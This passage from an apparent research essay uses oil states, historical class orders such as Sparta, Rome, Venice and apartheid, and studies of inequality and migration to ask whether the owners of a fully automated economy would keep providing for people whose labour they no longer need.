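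Andersen and Ross make the stronger case, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Assuming oil began to affect democracy in 1980, an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. Assuming it began in 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low for dictatorships, because the calculation includes democracies, which oil seems to affect much less. They also admit they can't prove that the seizure of oil profits caused the change.

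That explanation would matter a lot for poor countries that hosted foreign-owned robots but struggled to tax them. Like oil states in the 1950s, their governments might have little money for hospitals or police.

Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, say that researchers are perhaps further from agreement about oil's political effects than they were a decade or more earlier. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* describes research on the Arabian Peninsula that suggests the usual comparisons have survivorship bias. Oil and British protection helped tiny sheikhdoms such as Qatar survive as separate countries, while larger neighbours absorbed many poorer ones. Researchers can't count the absorbed sheikhdoms as dictatorships without oil, so oil may look more harmful than it is. Guyana began pumping oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds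 that oil has not so far fundamentally transformed its politics in the ways the resource curse theory suggests.

Most of these studies measure democracy, which is a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Qatar, for example, is undemocratic, but its citizens are very well off. Individual countries show better how differently rulers can spend the same kind of revenue.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

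Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, after more than sixty years as a stable democracy. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, says the country already had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government by then. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund worth over 1.7 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars per person. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, or roughly 9,000 dollars for each Norwegian.

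Norway is a good example of how a democracy can share a windfall, but its government has always needed its people's work. About 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults have jobs. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of Norway's national output in 1995, compared with 38 per cent in Oman and 46 per cent in Kuwait.

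Oman and Equatorial Guinea are closer to the society in question, because neither had strong institutions that could force its ruler to share. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare the two countries, which each received slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the men who would rule them for decades took power.

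In Oman, 159 of every thousand children died young in 1971. By 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea the rate fell only from 263 to 109 and remained above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The state there did little besides maintain security, and a small circle around the president kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog give infant mortality for Equatorial Guinea and child mortality for Oman. If Equatorial Guinea's figures leave out deaths after infancy, the real gap is wider.

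The comparison is still somewhat unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which had major oil income only from the mid-1990s, while Oman had exported oil since 1967. But fifteen years of that income was enough to do much more. A yearly income of 8,000 dollars per person is about 22 dollars a day, so roughly a seventh of it could have lifted everyone above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. Equatorial Guinea's ruler didn't provide for the people even though it would have been cheap, as it might be in an automated society.

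Fear of revolt probably explains much of the difference. When Sultan Qaboos overthrew his father in 1970, left-wing rebels controlled much of Oman's southern province of Dhofar. He fought them with help from British officers and Iranian troops, but he also offered amnesty and built roads, clinics and schools in the region. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states prefer to keep the money for themselves and a small group of allies, but spread it more widely when they face serious threats from below. They think this explains most of the Gulf monarchies' welfare states.

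Teodoro Obiang, who overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, faced no comparable rebellion. He feared his relatives and officers more, and for years Moroccan soldiers guarded him. Foreign protection can therefore support either kind of ruler, since it gave Qaboos time to win over his people but made it safer for Obiang to ignore his.

These two countries had about the same income per person, so income can't explain why they turned out so differently. It does limit what a ruler can offer, though. A government with 300 dollars of oil money per person can't buy everyone a comfortable life. Qatar and Kuwait can offer their citizens much more, partly because they have so few.

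### What rulers paid in 2011

The uprisings that began in Tunisia and Egypt in the winter of 2010–11 gave Gulf rulers reason to worry. Within days after Tunisia's president fled, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about 3,600 dollars, to every citizen, along with free basic food for more than a year. After protesters gathered in the Omani port of Sohar in February, the sultan promised 50,000 jobs and a monthly payment to the unemployed. Saudi Arabia announced programmes worth about 130 billion dollars, or nearly 7,000 dollars per citizen, spread over several years. The wealthier Gulf states also promised Oman and Bahrain 10 billion dollars each.

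This is good evidence that rulers provide more when they are frightened, though there are other possible explanations. Kuwait presented its gift as a way of marking two national anniversaries, and oil sold for over 100 dollars a barrel during much of 2011. But the high oil price explains only how rulers could afford such promises, not why several of them made large ones within weeks of the uprisings.

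Some of the money also paid for repression. The Saudi package included 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so the salaries both supported families and strengthened the security forces. In Bahrain, the king offered each family 1,000 dinars shortly before a planned day of protest, but an uprising still followed, and his forces crushed it.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that fear of revolt led Gulf rulers to build welfare states, but they expect such fear to stop having this effect. Like the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they doubt that rulers would keep paying for welfare once the danger had passed. They also expect AI surveillance and drones to make revolt much less of a threat.

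The worry that rulers would go back on their promises looks overstated in Oman's case. The Dhofar rebels lost in the mid-1970s, yet Oman kept expanding its public services for decades, and the system survived Sultan Qaboos's death in 2020. People had come to expect hospitals and government jobs, and they showed in 2011 that they would still protest. The point about AI is harder to answer. Omani rulers never knew who was planning the next protest, so it made sense to keep most people fairly content. Rulers with better surveillance could concentrate on the likely organisers instead.

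### How much would carry over to an automated society

Norway's advantage might carry over best if automation came to countries that were still working democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. But Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds that the evidence on oil-rich democracies is mixed, partly because there are so few of them. In Brazil, oil windfalls gave sitting mayors a strong advantage at the next election, though it did not last. Extra federal money also led to more corruption and less educated candidates. All these places still needed their workers, so they can't show whether voters would keep their existing rights once nobody needed their labour.

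Higher income per person should make provision more likely, because rulers could give everyone a comfortable life for a smaller share of what they have. But Equatorial Guinea shows that low cost isn't enough. Fear of revolt is the only one of these influences that clearly led dictators to provide for their people, and it would matter less as machines took over policing. The outlook is therefore worst for people who already live under a dictatorship when automation arrives, since they would have neither institutions like Norway's nor the Omanis' ability to frighten their ruler.

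A superpower with its own automated army wouldn't need foreign protection. A small state might still rely on a powerful ally, which could demand that the government treat its people better, or could help the government suppress them.

In the oil states of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about one resident in ten is a citizen, and migrants from countries such as India and Nepal do most of the work. The Gulf economies would stop without these migrants, yet they receive few of the benefits citizens get, which weakens the claim that rulers look after people who are useful. A migrant who strikes can lose his visa, and employers can easily replace him. People gain leverage from their work only if they can withhold it without being replaced, so many workers could lose that leverage long before machines did everything.

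The citizens live more like people in an automated society would, since others do most of the productive work and the state supports them. They have lived this way for two generations without abolishing their monarchies, which is some evidence that comfort can keep an unequal order stable. But the ruler decides who is a citizen, and since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. A government that paid each citizen a dividend from its machines could also save money by recognizing fewer citizens.

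Citizens and foreigners still staff the armies, police forces and ministries of every oil state, so rulers have to keep at least those people loyal. A salary in the interior ministry often supports a large family, so some of the oil money reaches people well beyond the ruler's circle. If machines did these jobs, those families would lose that income unless the ruler chose to replace it.

Rulers of oil states also need foreign buyers, and their income falls with the price of oil. In 2020, when the pandemic cut the price sharply, Saudi Arabia raised its sales tax from 5 to 15 per cent and stopped a monthly allowance for state employees, and no uprising followed. A country that used its machines to supply itself would not depend on foreign customers in this way, but one that lived by selling AI services could lose its income even faster if a rival offered better ones.

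Rulers who expect to lose oil income can also become more interested in their people. Drago and Laine note that Saudi Arabia tried to improve its treatment of women as it began preparing for a future with less oil, when it would need more of its citizens to work. Rulers who expected their machines to keep producing would not have this reason to prepare their people for jobs.

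## How long past class orders lasted and what ended them

The oil monarchies have supported their citizens for only two or three generations, but some older class orders lasted for centuries. Nearly all of these orders lived off the work of the people they ruled, and every one relied on people to enforce its rule. So for judging an automated society, the reasons these orders lasted or ended matter more than how long they lasted.

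| Order | How long it lasted | Did rulers need the labour of the ruled? | Who enforced it | What strained it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta's rule over Messenia | About 300 years, to 369 BC | Yes, for food | The citizens themselves | Revolts and a shrinking citizen body | A Theban invasion |
| Senate rule in Rome after slavery spread | About 170 years, to 27 BC | They needed slaves to farm and citizens to fight | Citizen armies | Landless citizens and ambitious generals | Civil wars, then autocracy |
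| Venice's closed nobility | 500 years, 1297–1797 | Yes, as sailors and craftsmen | A secret council with its own police | Plots in the early decades | A French invasion |
| Slavery in the American South | About 200 years, to 1865 | Yes, above all for cotton | Owners, patrols and militias | Escapes and conflict with the North | Defeat in the Civil War |
| Apartheid in South Africa | 46 years, 1948–1994 | Yes, in mines, farms and factories | Police and army | Strikes, uprisings and sanctions | Negotiation and an election |

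Outside armies ended three of these orders. Their subjects helped weaken several of them, but never overthrew their rulers without help from outsiders or a split within the ruling class.

In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, nearly half a million enslaved people outnumbered the whites by more than ten to one. They rose in 1791, while the French Revolution was dividing the colonists, and by 1804 they had defeated British and French armies and founded their own state. In the imagined country of fifty million people, everyone else would outnumber the owners by about four hundred to one, so the owners would need much better guards than the colonists had.

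### Rulers who lived off the ruled

Sparta conquered neighbouring Messenia in the eighth century BC and put down a great revolt there in the seventh. The Messenians became helots, unfree farmers who worked the land for Spartan masters. The ancient travel writer Pausanias reports that they had to bring half of their produce to Sparta (translated in UBC's *CLST 320 (Greek and Roman Slavery) Handout*, 2015). Hodkinson (2009), in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, describes Sparta's citizens as rentier landowners. They lived on income from property, as the owners in an automated society would, but their land yielded nothing unless the helots worked it.

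The helots greatly outnumbered the citizens, as the historian Cartledge points out, and the citizens trained all their lives to fight. Thucydides thought that most Spartan institutions existed to guard against the helots. According to Plutarch, Spartan magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that a citizen could kill one without committing murder. Nearly all of this evidence comes from non-Spartans, and Hodkinson thinks ancient and modern writers have often made Sparta seem more exceptional than it was.

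Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that Sparta's helots had often attacked their masters and were always waiting for their masters to suffer some misfortune. Crete also had unfree farmers, but they did not revolt. He thought this was because Crete's neighbouring cities also had serfs and would gain nothing by helping rebels, while Sparta's neighbours were its enemies. If he was right, an automated class society would be safer among similar societies than beside a country that had shared out its machines among its people.

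Sparta relied on its own citizens as guards, and their numbers fell. A man had to contribute food to a communal mess to keep his citizenship, and as land ownership became more concentrated, many men could no longer do so. Herodotus mentions about 8,000 Spartans in 480 BC, but only 700 full citizens fought at the battle of Leuctra in 371, where Thebes broke Sparta's power. The Theban general Epaminondas then invaded and freed Messenia. As rich Spartans acquired their neighbours' land, they lost the citizens they needed to defend it, a problem that owners with an automated army would not have.

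Even during the invasion, about 6,000 helots volunteered to defend Sparta in return for freedom. Others stayed unfree in Laconia, Sparta's home region, for well over a century afterwards. By the middle of the third century BC, perhaps a hundred rich people owned the land there, according to Nigel Kennell's study *Agreste genus*. Two kings tried to cancel debts and share out land, largely because they needed soldiers. The landowners had the first king killed. The second carried out his reform, but a foreign army soon drove him from power.

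Slaveholders in the American South depended just as completely on the people they enslaved, but that dependence gave the enslaved little leverage in peacetime. Anyone who refused to work risked a whipping or sale away from their family. In 1860 nearly 4 million enslaved people made up about a third of the population of the slave states. Most white families owned no slaves, yet white men served in the patrols and militias that caught runaways and crushed revolts. Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion in Virginia lasted only about two days.

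The Civil War gave slaves a chance to withdraw their labour. When Union armies came near, several hundred thousand people left the plantations, depriving the Confederacy of workers. About 180,000 black soldiers, many of them former slaves, served in the Union army. In an automated society, people without jobs could still guide an invader or sabotage a power line, but an invader with an automated army would have much less use for them.

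Black South Africans could strike without waiting for an invasion, though at great risk. In 1946 police crushed a strike by black mineworkers within a week. The National Party won power two years later and built apartheid on older laws that had reserved most of the land for whites. In early 1973 tens of thousands of workers struck in and around Durban, and many won higher pay because their employers could not easily replace so many at once. The government recognised black trade unions in 1979, partly hoping to control them. By 1987 the mineworkers' union could call out about 300,000 men for three weeks, although the strike failed and the companies dismissed tens of thousands of them.

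Other pressures were also severe. Townships rose in revolt, foreign banks refused to renew loans in 1985, and after the Cold War the government could no longer present itself as a useful ally against communism. We therefore cannot tell how much the strikes achieved by themselves. But they gave employers a direct reason to want a settlement, and in 1985 some of the country's leading businessmen flew to Zambia to meet exiled leaders of the African National Congress.

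South Africa's 1994 election ended white rule but left most property with its owners. Twenty years later, the country had the highest income Gini on record. The economic division that white rule had protected remained after the majority gained control of the state.

### When slaves replaced free farmers

Rome is the nearest ancient parallel to a society in which machines displace workers. From about 200 BC, its conquests brought huge numbers of slaves to Italy. According to ancient writers, the rich bought or seized small farms, put slaves to work on them and left free citizens without work. Archaeologists have found many small farms from the period, so the displacement was probably less complete than those writers claimed. Modern estimates of the slave share of Italy's population under Augustus range from under a fifth to over a third.

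The displaced farmers still had some leverage because Rome needed soldiers. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus passed a law giving public land to poor citizens, partly so that more of them would qualify for the army. A group of senators and their followers beat him to death. In 107 BC the general Marius began accepting volunteers who owned no property. These soldiers relied on their commander to get them land when they left the army, and some commanders used their loyalty against the state. Sulla marched on Rome in 88 BC, and generals fought civil wars on and off until 30 BC.

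Slaves had replaced these men as workers, but generals still needed them as soldiers. Workers displaced by machines might be just as dangerous to their rulers if the army still recruited people. If the army had already been automated, an ambitious general would have no reason to promise them land.

The autocracy that Augustus set up after the wars fed Rome's poor. The government had begun selling cheap grain to citizens in the city in 123 BC and giving it away in 58 BC. Julius Caesar cut the number of recipients from 320,000 to 150,000 and sent 80,000 citizens to colonies overseas. Under Augustus, about 200,000 men each received roughly 33 kilograms of wheat a month, more than one man could eat but not enough for a family.

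Later emperors kept the dole going for centuries, so an autocracy can evidently keep up a modest payment long after the crisis that led to it. But the dole went only to citizens in the capital, who lived close enough to riot outside the palace. Poor farmers elsewhere in Italy could expect far less. This suggests that owners who pay for peace might pay more to people who could cause more trouble.

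The western Roman Empire lasted more than four and a half centuries after Augustus died, although soldiers murdered many of his successors. Rich landowners lived off slaves and tenants for most of that time. As in the modern dictatorships Svolik studied, men at the top kept overthrowing one another without freeing the people below them.

### How Venice closed its ruling class

Medieval Venice grew rich on trade with the eastern Mediterranean. Under a contract called the *colleganza*, a merchant without money could make a voyage with an investor's capital and share the profit, so poor men could become rich and rich men could lose their place. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, measured this mobility using 8,178 names from lists of the Great Council, the city's parliament. Of the 162 families that held seats in the early to mid-1260s, 47 had lost them all by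 the mid-1290s. By then, fifty new families, most of them involved in long-distance trade, held 13 per cent of the seats.

The established families stopped this. After four failed attempts, they passed a rule in February 1297 that made it easy for recent members to keep their seats and hard for newcomers to enter. By 1323 a man could join only if his father and grandfather had sat in the council. Families had been leaving the council at 1.2 per cent a year, and the rate now fell to about 0.14 per cent. At the old rate, about 30 out of a hundred families would still have had seats a century later, compared with about 87 at the new rate.

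The first two serious plots failed partly by luck. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and eleven associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited outside in St Mark's Square. Someone had overheard the plan, and the council executed the twelve that night. In 1310 a defector revealed plans for an armed rising the evening before it began, and a storm then kept two groups of rebels from coordinating their attack. Historians disagree about whether the rebels mainly opposed the closure or were pursuing personal and family quarrels.

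The nobles responded with repression and bribery. Within a month of the second revolt they set up the Council of Ten to hunt down its supporters, and by 1319 the Ten had their own police. Meanwhile the nobles had been admitting families that might have led the next revolt. Of the 257 families in the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the closure. The council grew from about 415 members to about 950. In Puga and Trefler's model of these events, the richest merchants first bring dangerous newcomers into the ruling group, and the enlarged group then keeps the best trade for itself. The nobles took the second step over the next decade by reserving for themselves the state's galley convoys, which carried silk and spices.

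Buying off 107 families was far cheaper than making a whole city comfortable. Owners would save money in the same way by buying off likely organisers, as long as the people they left out could not find new leaders.

The violence ended after 1355, when the Ten quickly defeated a plot by the doge, the city's head of state. The order then lasted more than four centuries. A class order may therefore be in most danger while its founders are still excluding people who remember having a chance to join the ruling class. If so, estimates that assume the same risk of collapse every year understate the risk in the first decades and overstate it later.

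Venice's nobles kept power long after its economy fell behind those of its rivals. They sold noble rank to more than a hundred families to pay for later wars. Economic decline alone did not end their rule, which lasted until Napoleon's army threatened the city in 1797 and the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

### When rulers wanted the land but not the people

Sparta and the American South kept people in subjection because their work was valuable. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands faced a different choice when they stopped needing their tenants.

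Before the mid-eighteenth century, a Highland chief's power depended partly on how many of his tenants would fight for him. After the British government defeated the Jacobite rising at Culloden in 1746, it broke the chiefs' military power, and many of them came to care more about rent. Sheep farmers paid more than small tenants, so landlords evicted whole communities over the next century in the Highland Clearances.

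Many landlords at first tried to keep the people they had evicted. They moved them to the coast to gather kelp, a seaweed whose ash manufacturers used in soap and glass, and supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed in the 1820s and potato blight brought famine in the 1840s, landlords began to pay for their tenants' passage to Canada. The change shows how much the tenants' treatment had depended on the demand for their work.

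Highland tenants who remained eventually won protection without becoming more useful to their landlords. Many received the vote in 1884, and after rent strikes and land occupations, Parliament gave them secure tenure in 1886. This is good evidence that people can win protection through politics after their economic value has fallen. But the tenants were a small part of a country whose other workers were indispensable, and only their landlords had much money at stake.

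The Cherokee lost their land even though they had legal rights. White settlers in Georgia wanted the land, and cotton planters didn't need Cherokee labor because they already had slaves. By the 1820s the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory, but the state ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained in the East and forced them to move west, and perhaps 4,000 people died.

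The United States also used food to coerce peoples it had confined to reservations. Settlers and hunters had killed most of the bison the Lakota lived on, and many Lakota came to depend on government rations. In 1876 Congress refused to pay for more rations until the Lakota gave up the Black Hills, where prospectors had found gold. A government could withhold a basic income in the same way.

Apartheid combined subordination with removal. Between 1960 and 1983, the South African government forced about 3.5 million people to move, many of them to crowded rural "homelands" with little good land or work. In a 1967 circular, the government said that Africans who were no longer fit for work, or whom the labour market no longer needed, should go to the homelands. Officials also tried to keep able-bodied workers within reach of the mines and factories.

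These removals are a closer precedent for full automation than slavery is in one respect, because rulers gained little or nothing by keeping the people. But the Cherokee were a small nation facing a country of millions, while the unneeded people in an automated society would be the majority. Highlanders could find work in Glasgow or land in Canada, but if every country were fully automated, few would have any reason to take people in. Owners also might not want the land under most homes, because they could build a data centre in a desert.

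Automation alone therefore seems unlikely to lead to mass expulsion across a border. Moving people within a country would be much easier and could be done without soldiers. If land near cities and power stations became very expensive, rents could push people on fixed payments towards cheaper, remote places. They would depend on the owners without being useful to them, much like families in the homelands. Reservations have existed in the United States for well over a century, so such an arrangement can last, at least when the dependent group is small.

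### Families that outlast their order

The end of an order does not always ruin the families that ran it. In *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) matched the surnames of about 10,000 households in a 1427 tax survey of Florence with those of about 52,000 people who paid tax in the city in 2011. The survey had recorded the households' occupations and property. Barone and Mocetti then compared the average fortunes of people with the same surname in the two periods.

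A study of Florentine surnames found that when one family had earned 10 per cent more than another in 1427, people with its surname earned about 0.4 per cent more in 2011. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 would earn about 5 per cent more today than descendants of a family at the 10th percentile. The same comparison for property wealth gives a difference of 12 per cent.

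These differences are small but surprising. If each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, only about a millionth of the original would remain after twenty generations. For 4 per cent to remain, each generation would have to keep about 85 per cent on average. Barone and Mocetti find that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, so earlier generations probably kept more than 85 per cent and recent ones less.

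People can share a surname without being related, but such false matches would tend to hide a link between ancestors and descendants. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine names, the estimates stayed the same or rose slightly. They also reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the results showed a link as strong as the real one. The comparison leaves out families that died out or left Florence, and they cannot entirely rule out bias from this.

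The Chinese Communists tried to break this kind of inheritance. They confiscated landlords' land around 1950, and during the Cultural Revolution they closed schools and universities and persecuted families from the old elite. *Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) finds that these measures made people much more equal for a time. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16 per cent more than other people and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling. The researchers attribute this to skills and values passed on by parents and to surviving family networks.

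Slaveholders' families recovered too. Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson compared white Southerners who had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. Those who had owned more slaves lost more of their wealth through emancipation, but by 1900 their sons had almost caught up with the sons of those who had owned fewer.

None of these families kept their former power, and earning 5 or 16 per cent more than average doesn't make anyone part of a ruling class. The studies are better evidence of how hard it is to erase an advantage than of how long a class order lasts. Under full automation, a family that lost its machines could not recover by sending its children into good careers, so confiscation might have a more lasting effect than it had in China. But families that kept their machines would face no competition from talented people working their way up,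 so their advantage might fade even more slowly than it did in Florence.

### What has reduced inequality

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from violence or disaster. Oxfam's *The Great Leveller* quotes him listing the causes as "mass mobilization warfare, transformative revolution, state failure and lethal pandemics". Between such events, he argues, inequality rose or stayed high. Inference's *Equal by Catastrophe* reports that he finds this pattern in societies at very different levels of development and concludes that stability favoured inequality.

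If he is right, a very unequal society lasting for decades would not be unusual. But some of the mechanisms behind his list depend much more than others on rulers needing people.

Mass war reduced inequality partly because governments needed ordinary people to fight and to make weapons. A war between automated armies could still destroy factories, but it would give their owners no reason to reward anyone else.

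Plague reduced inequality through the labour market. De Zwart (2019), in *The Global History of Inequality*, explains that the Black Death killed so many people that workers' incomes rose. Landlords had to compete for the remaining workers. In a fully automated economy, an epidemic would not make the survivors' work more valuable, though it would leave the owners with fewer people to support. Scarcity did not always help workers even when their labour was essential, since lords in much of eastern Europe later forced their peasants into serfdom.

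A revolution can succeed even if the economy does not need the rebels' work, but it usually requires soldiers who will not stop them. Russia's monarchy fell in 1917 after troops in the capital joined the crowds they were supposed to disperse. Rebels could not win this way against machines that obeyed orders. A revolution's gains can also be temporary. De Zwart cites research on Bolivia, where inequality fell after the revolution of 1952 but later rose again.

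Of the things that ended past class orders, state collapse depends least on anyone's need for workers. Large fortunes rely on a state to enforce titles to land, debts and shares, and they shrink when it fails. According to De Zwart, the sizes of ancient houses suggest that inequality peaked when the Roman Empire was at its height and declined after it fell. A collapse could ruin the owners of machines in the same way, but it would also end the income of everyone who lived on payments from the state.

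De Zwart thinks Scheidel is too quick to credit violence for reducing inequality. Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral in the Second World War, but inequality fell in both during the first half of the twentieth century (the Swiss evidence is thin). In Western countries it kept falling into the 1970s, long after the war ended. In Chile the Gini coefficient fell from 0.60 to 0.45 between 1870 and 1900, and Spain became considerably more equal after 1953 while its economy grew quickly. Scheidel spends about 230 pages on disasters and about 40 on peaceful change, and he never says how large a fall in inequality must be to count. Iacono (2018), in *Book Review*, also hopes other scholars will look for peaceful routes to equality.

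Germany's recent history fits Scheidel's argument especially poorly. Its Gini coefficient for income before taxes and benefits rose from below 0.4 in 1970 to above 0.5 in 2010, but the figure after taxes and benefits stayed at about 0.3. A democracy can evidently offset a large rise in inequality without a catastrophe.

These objections make Scheidel's strongest claim hard to defend, but they are less reassuring about automation. De Zwart credits much of twentieth-century equality to trade unions and to voters who built welfare states. Under full automation, workers would have no leverage from strikes, so they would have to rely on votes alone.

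Scheidel treats the disasters as outside shocks, separate from inequality, but Milanović argues that inequality helped cause the First World War. In his account, rich Europeans had more savings than they could profitably invest at home, so they invested abroad, and their governments fought to control the places where the money went. This explanation is controversial. If something like it is true, an unequal order might create the conflict that destroys it even if its own people never rebel.

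### Why the famous cases can mislead

Sparta and Venice are famous partly because they lasted, and orders that failed quickly left less behind. In 411 BC a group of rich Athenians overthrew the city's democracy, but their government fell within four months. The sailors of the Athenian fleet, many of them poor citizens, had refused to accept the new government, and Athens could not fight its war without them. A second oligarchy, which Sparta helped set up in 404 BC, lasted less than a year.

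The class orders that lasted longest can be a misleading guide to how stable such orders usually were. Suppose a thousand class orders began in the past and each had a 2 per cent chance of ending in any year. Half would have ended within about 34 years, but about two would have lasted three hundred. Anyone who knew only those two would greatly overestimate how long the rest lasted. Yet about 55 per cent would have lasted thirty years, so a class order can survive for decades without being as durable as Venice's.

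This can't be properly corrected for, because nobody has a complete list of past class orders with their start and end dates. The end date also often depends on what counts as an ending. The Roman Republic fell in 27 BC, but its landowners remained rich for centuries, and white rule in South Africa ended without most white families losing their property.

A complete list would still consist almost entirely of rulers who depended on the labor of the people they ruled. That dependence gave the ruled some leverage, and it also gave the rulers a reason to keep them alive. A Spartan landowner who starved his helots would have gone hungry himself, and an American slaveholder whose workers died lost expensive property. The owners of automated production would not have that reason to keep people fed, because they would not depend on their labor.

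## Could poor regions disturb rich ones?

Outside armies overthrew the Spartans in Messenia, the nobles in Venice and the slaveholders in the American South. But those armies came from Thebes, France and the Northern states, none of which was much poorer than its enemy. A poor region facing an automated rich one would have far fewer resources for war. To threaten the rich region's class order, it would have to make the rulers spend ruinously, quarrel among themselves or lose control of their forces.

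### Two centuries of unequal countries

Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, estimates how unequal the world would be if everyone received their own country's average income. The table gives the Gini coefficient for this scenario.

| Year | Gini between countries |
|---|---|
| 1820 | 0.17 |
| 1870 | 0.32 |
| 1910 | 0.43 |
| 1950 | 0.56 |
| 1980 | 0.56 |
| 1988 | 0.63 |
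| 2003 | 0.60 |
| 2018 | 0.47 |

The figures from 1988 on use household surveys instead of national output, so the change of method may explain the jump after 1980. A separate series from WID.world, which measures inequality among all the world's people, has a similar shape. Its Gini rose from 0.60 in 1820 to 0.72 in 1910 and was still 0.72 in 2000.

Poor countries never fought a general war against rich ones in all that time. Both world wars were mainly fights among industrial powers. This is good evidence that a wide gap doesn't lead to war by itself. However, for most of this period rich countries wanted poor countries' workers and customers, and poor countries could hope to catch up. Milanovic attributes the recent narrowing of the gap to the rise of Asia, especially China, and much of that rise depended on selling what cheap labour produced.

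Poor regions have sometimes shaken rich governments by fighting for independence. The Algerian war brought down France's Fourth Republic in 1958. In 1974, Portuguese officers who were tired of thirteen years of war in Africa overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted almost half a century. Within about a year, the new government had nationalised the banks and farm workers had begun occupying large estates. The rebels fought only in Africa, but they kept the war going until the Portuguese army turned on its own government. A government with an automated army would have no tired officers who could overthrow it.

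### Migration and what it costs to stop it

About 860,000 people reached Greece by sea in 2015. The following spring, governments in the Balkans closed their borders, and the European Union promised 6 billion euros for refugees in Turkey in return for Turkey's help in stopping the boats. That was roughly 0.04 per cent of the EU's annual output. Sea arrivals fell to about 173,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2017.

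The United States has spent much more. In July 2025 Congress approved about 170 billion dollars for immigration enforcement over roughly four years, including detention and deportation inside the country. That is about 0.14 per cent of American output a year. Border Patrol agents caught about 250,000 people crossing from Mexico in December 2023 but only about 7,000 in March 2025. That fall came before the new money, so the money couldn't have caused it. Tighter asylum rules and enforcement by Mexico's own police explain part of it.

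Rich countries can keep most people out by spending very little relative to their wealth. The harm to migrants is far greater, and over 30,000 have died or disappeared in the Mediterranean since 2014. The migrants who arrived in 2015 also increased support for anti-immigration parties across Europe, but no rich country came close to losing control of its territory or its property laws.

Governments along migration routes gained more leverage than the migrants did. In May 2021, during a quarrel with Spain over Western Sahara, Morocco relaxed its border controls, and about 8,000 people entered the Spanish city of Ceuta in two days. Ten months later Spain endorsed Morocco's plan for the territory, though it had other reasons to want good relations with Morocco. A country far from any rich country's border can't apply this kind of pressure.

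Support for immigration could weaken long before machines can do everything. The Argument points out that if AI replaced only office workers, many of them would look for the manual jobs that immigrants do now.

### Withholding minerals, energy and sites

Countries withholding a resource had their biggest success in 1973, when Arab oil producers cut supplies and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Rich countries fell into recession, and a great deal of income moved to the exporters. Importers then drilled in the North Sea and Alaska and built cars that used less fuel, which helped bring the price down in the 1980s.

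The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in many batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. But many carmakers were already switching to batteries without cobalt. Indonesia gained a more lasting benefit when it banned raw nickel ore exports in 2020, because foreign companies, mostly Chinese, built smelters there. An exporter's leverage depends on how long buyers need to find a substitute. If buyers hold two years' supply and a new mine takes five years to open, the exporter has three years in which to bargain.

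A military base is usually easier to replace. Niger made American troops leave in 2024 and give up a drone base that had cost about $110 million, but this did the United States no serious harm.

Much of the Gulf's oil travels through the Strait of Hormuz, which has no good substitute. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, daily transits fell from 129 ships to four, according to Arab News' *UNCTAD forecasts zero maritime trade growth in 2026 as shipping disruptions mount* (2026). Crude oil prices rose by 27 per cent and liquefied gas prices by 74 per cent between 27 February and 9 March. In late November, counts of daily traffic still ranged from only four to 28 ships, according to The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead* (2026).

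Iran is much poorer than the Gulf states, but the shock hurt the poor as well as the rich. The UN's trade agency, UNCTAD, estimated that a lasting 70 to 80 per cent rise in the cost of ship fuel would raise consumer prices by 0.19 per cent worldwide and 0.35 per cent in the least developed countries. The estimate excludes what people pay for energy itself.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea

The Houthis are an armed movement that rules much of Yemen, one of the world's poorest countries. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, saying they were doing so to support the Palestinians in Gaza. By the end of 2024 they had attacked more than a hundred ships and sunk two. Most large shipping companies sent their ships around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal.

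Traffic took years to recover. In May 2025, tonnage through Suez was still about 70 per cent below its 2023 average, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). In the last week of November 2026, an average of 25 ships a day passed through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, compared with about 75 before the attacks. Those counts come from the International Monetary Fund's satellite tracking, reported in Mereja's *Shipping lines return to Suez*.

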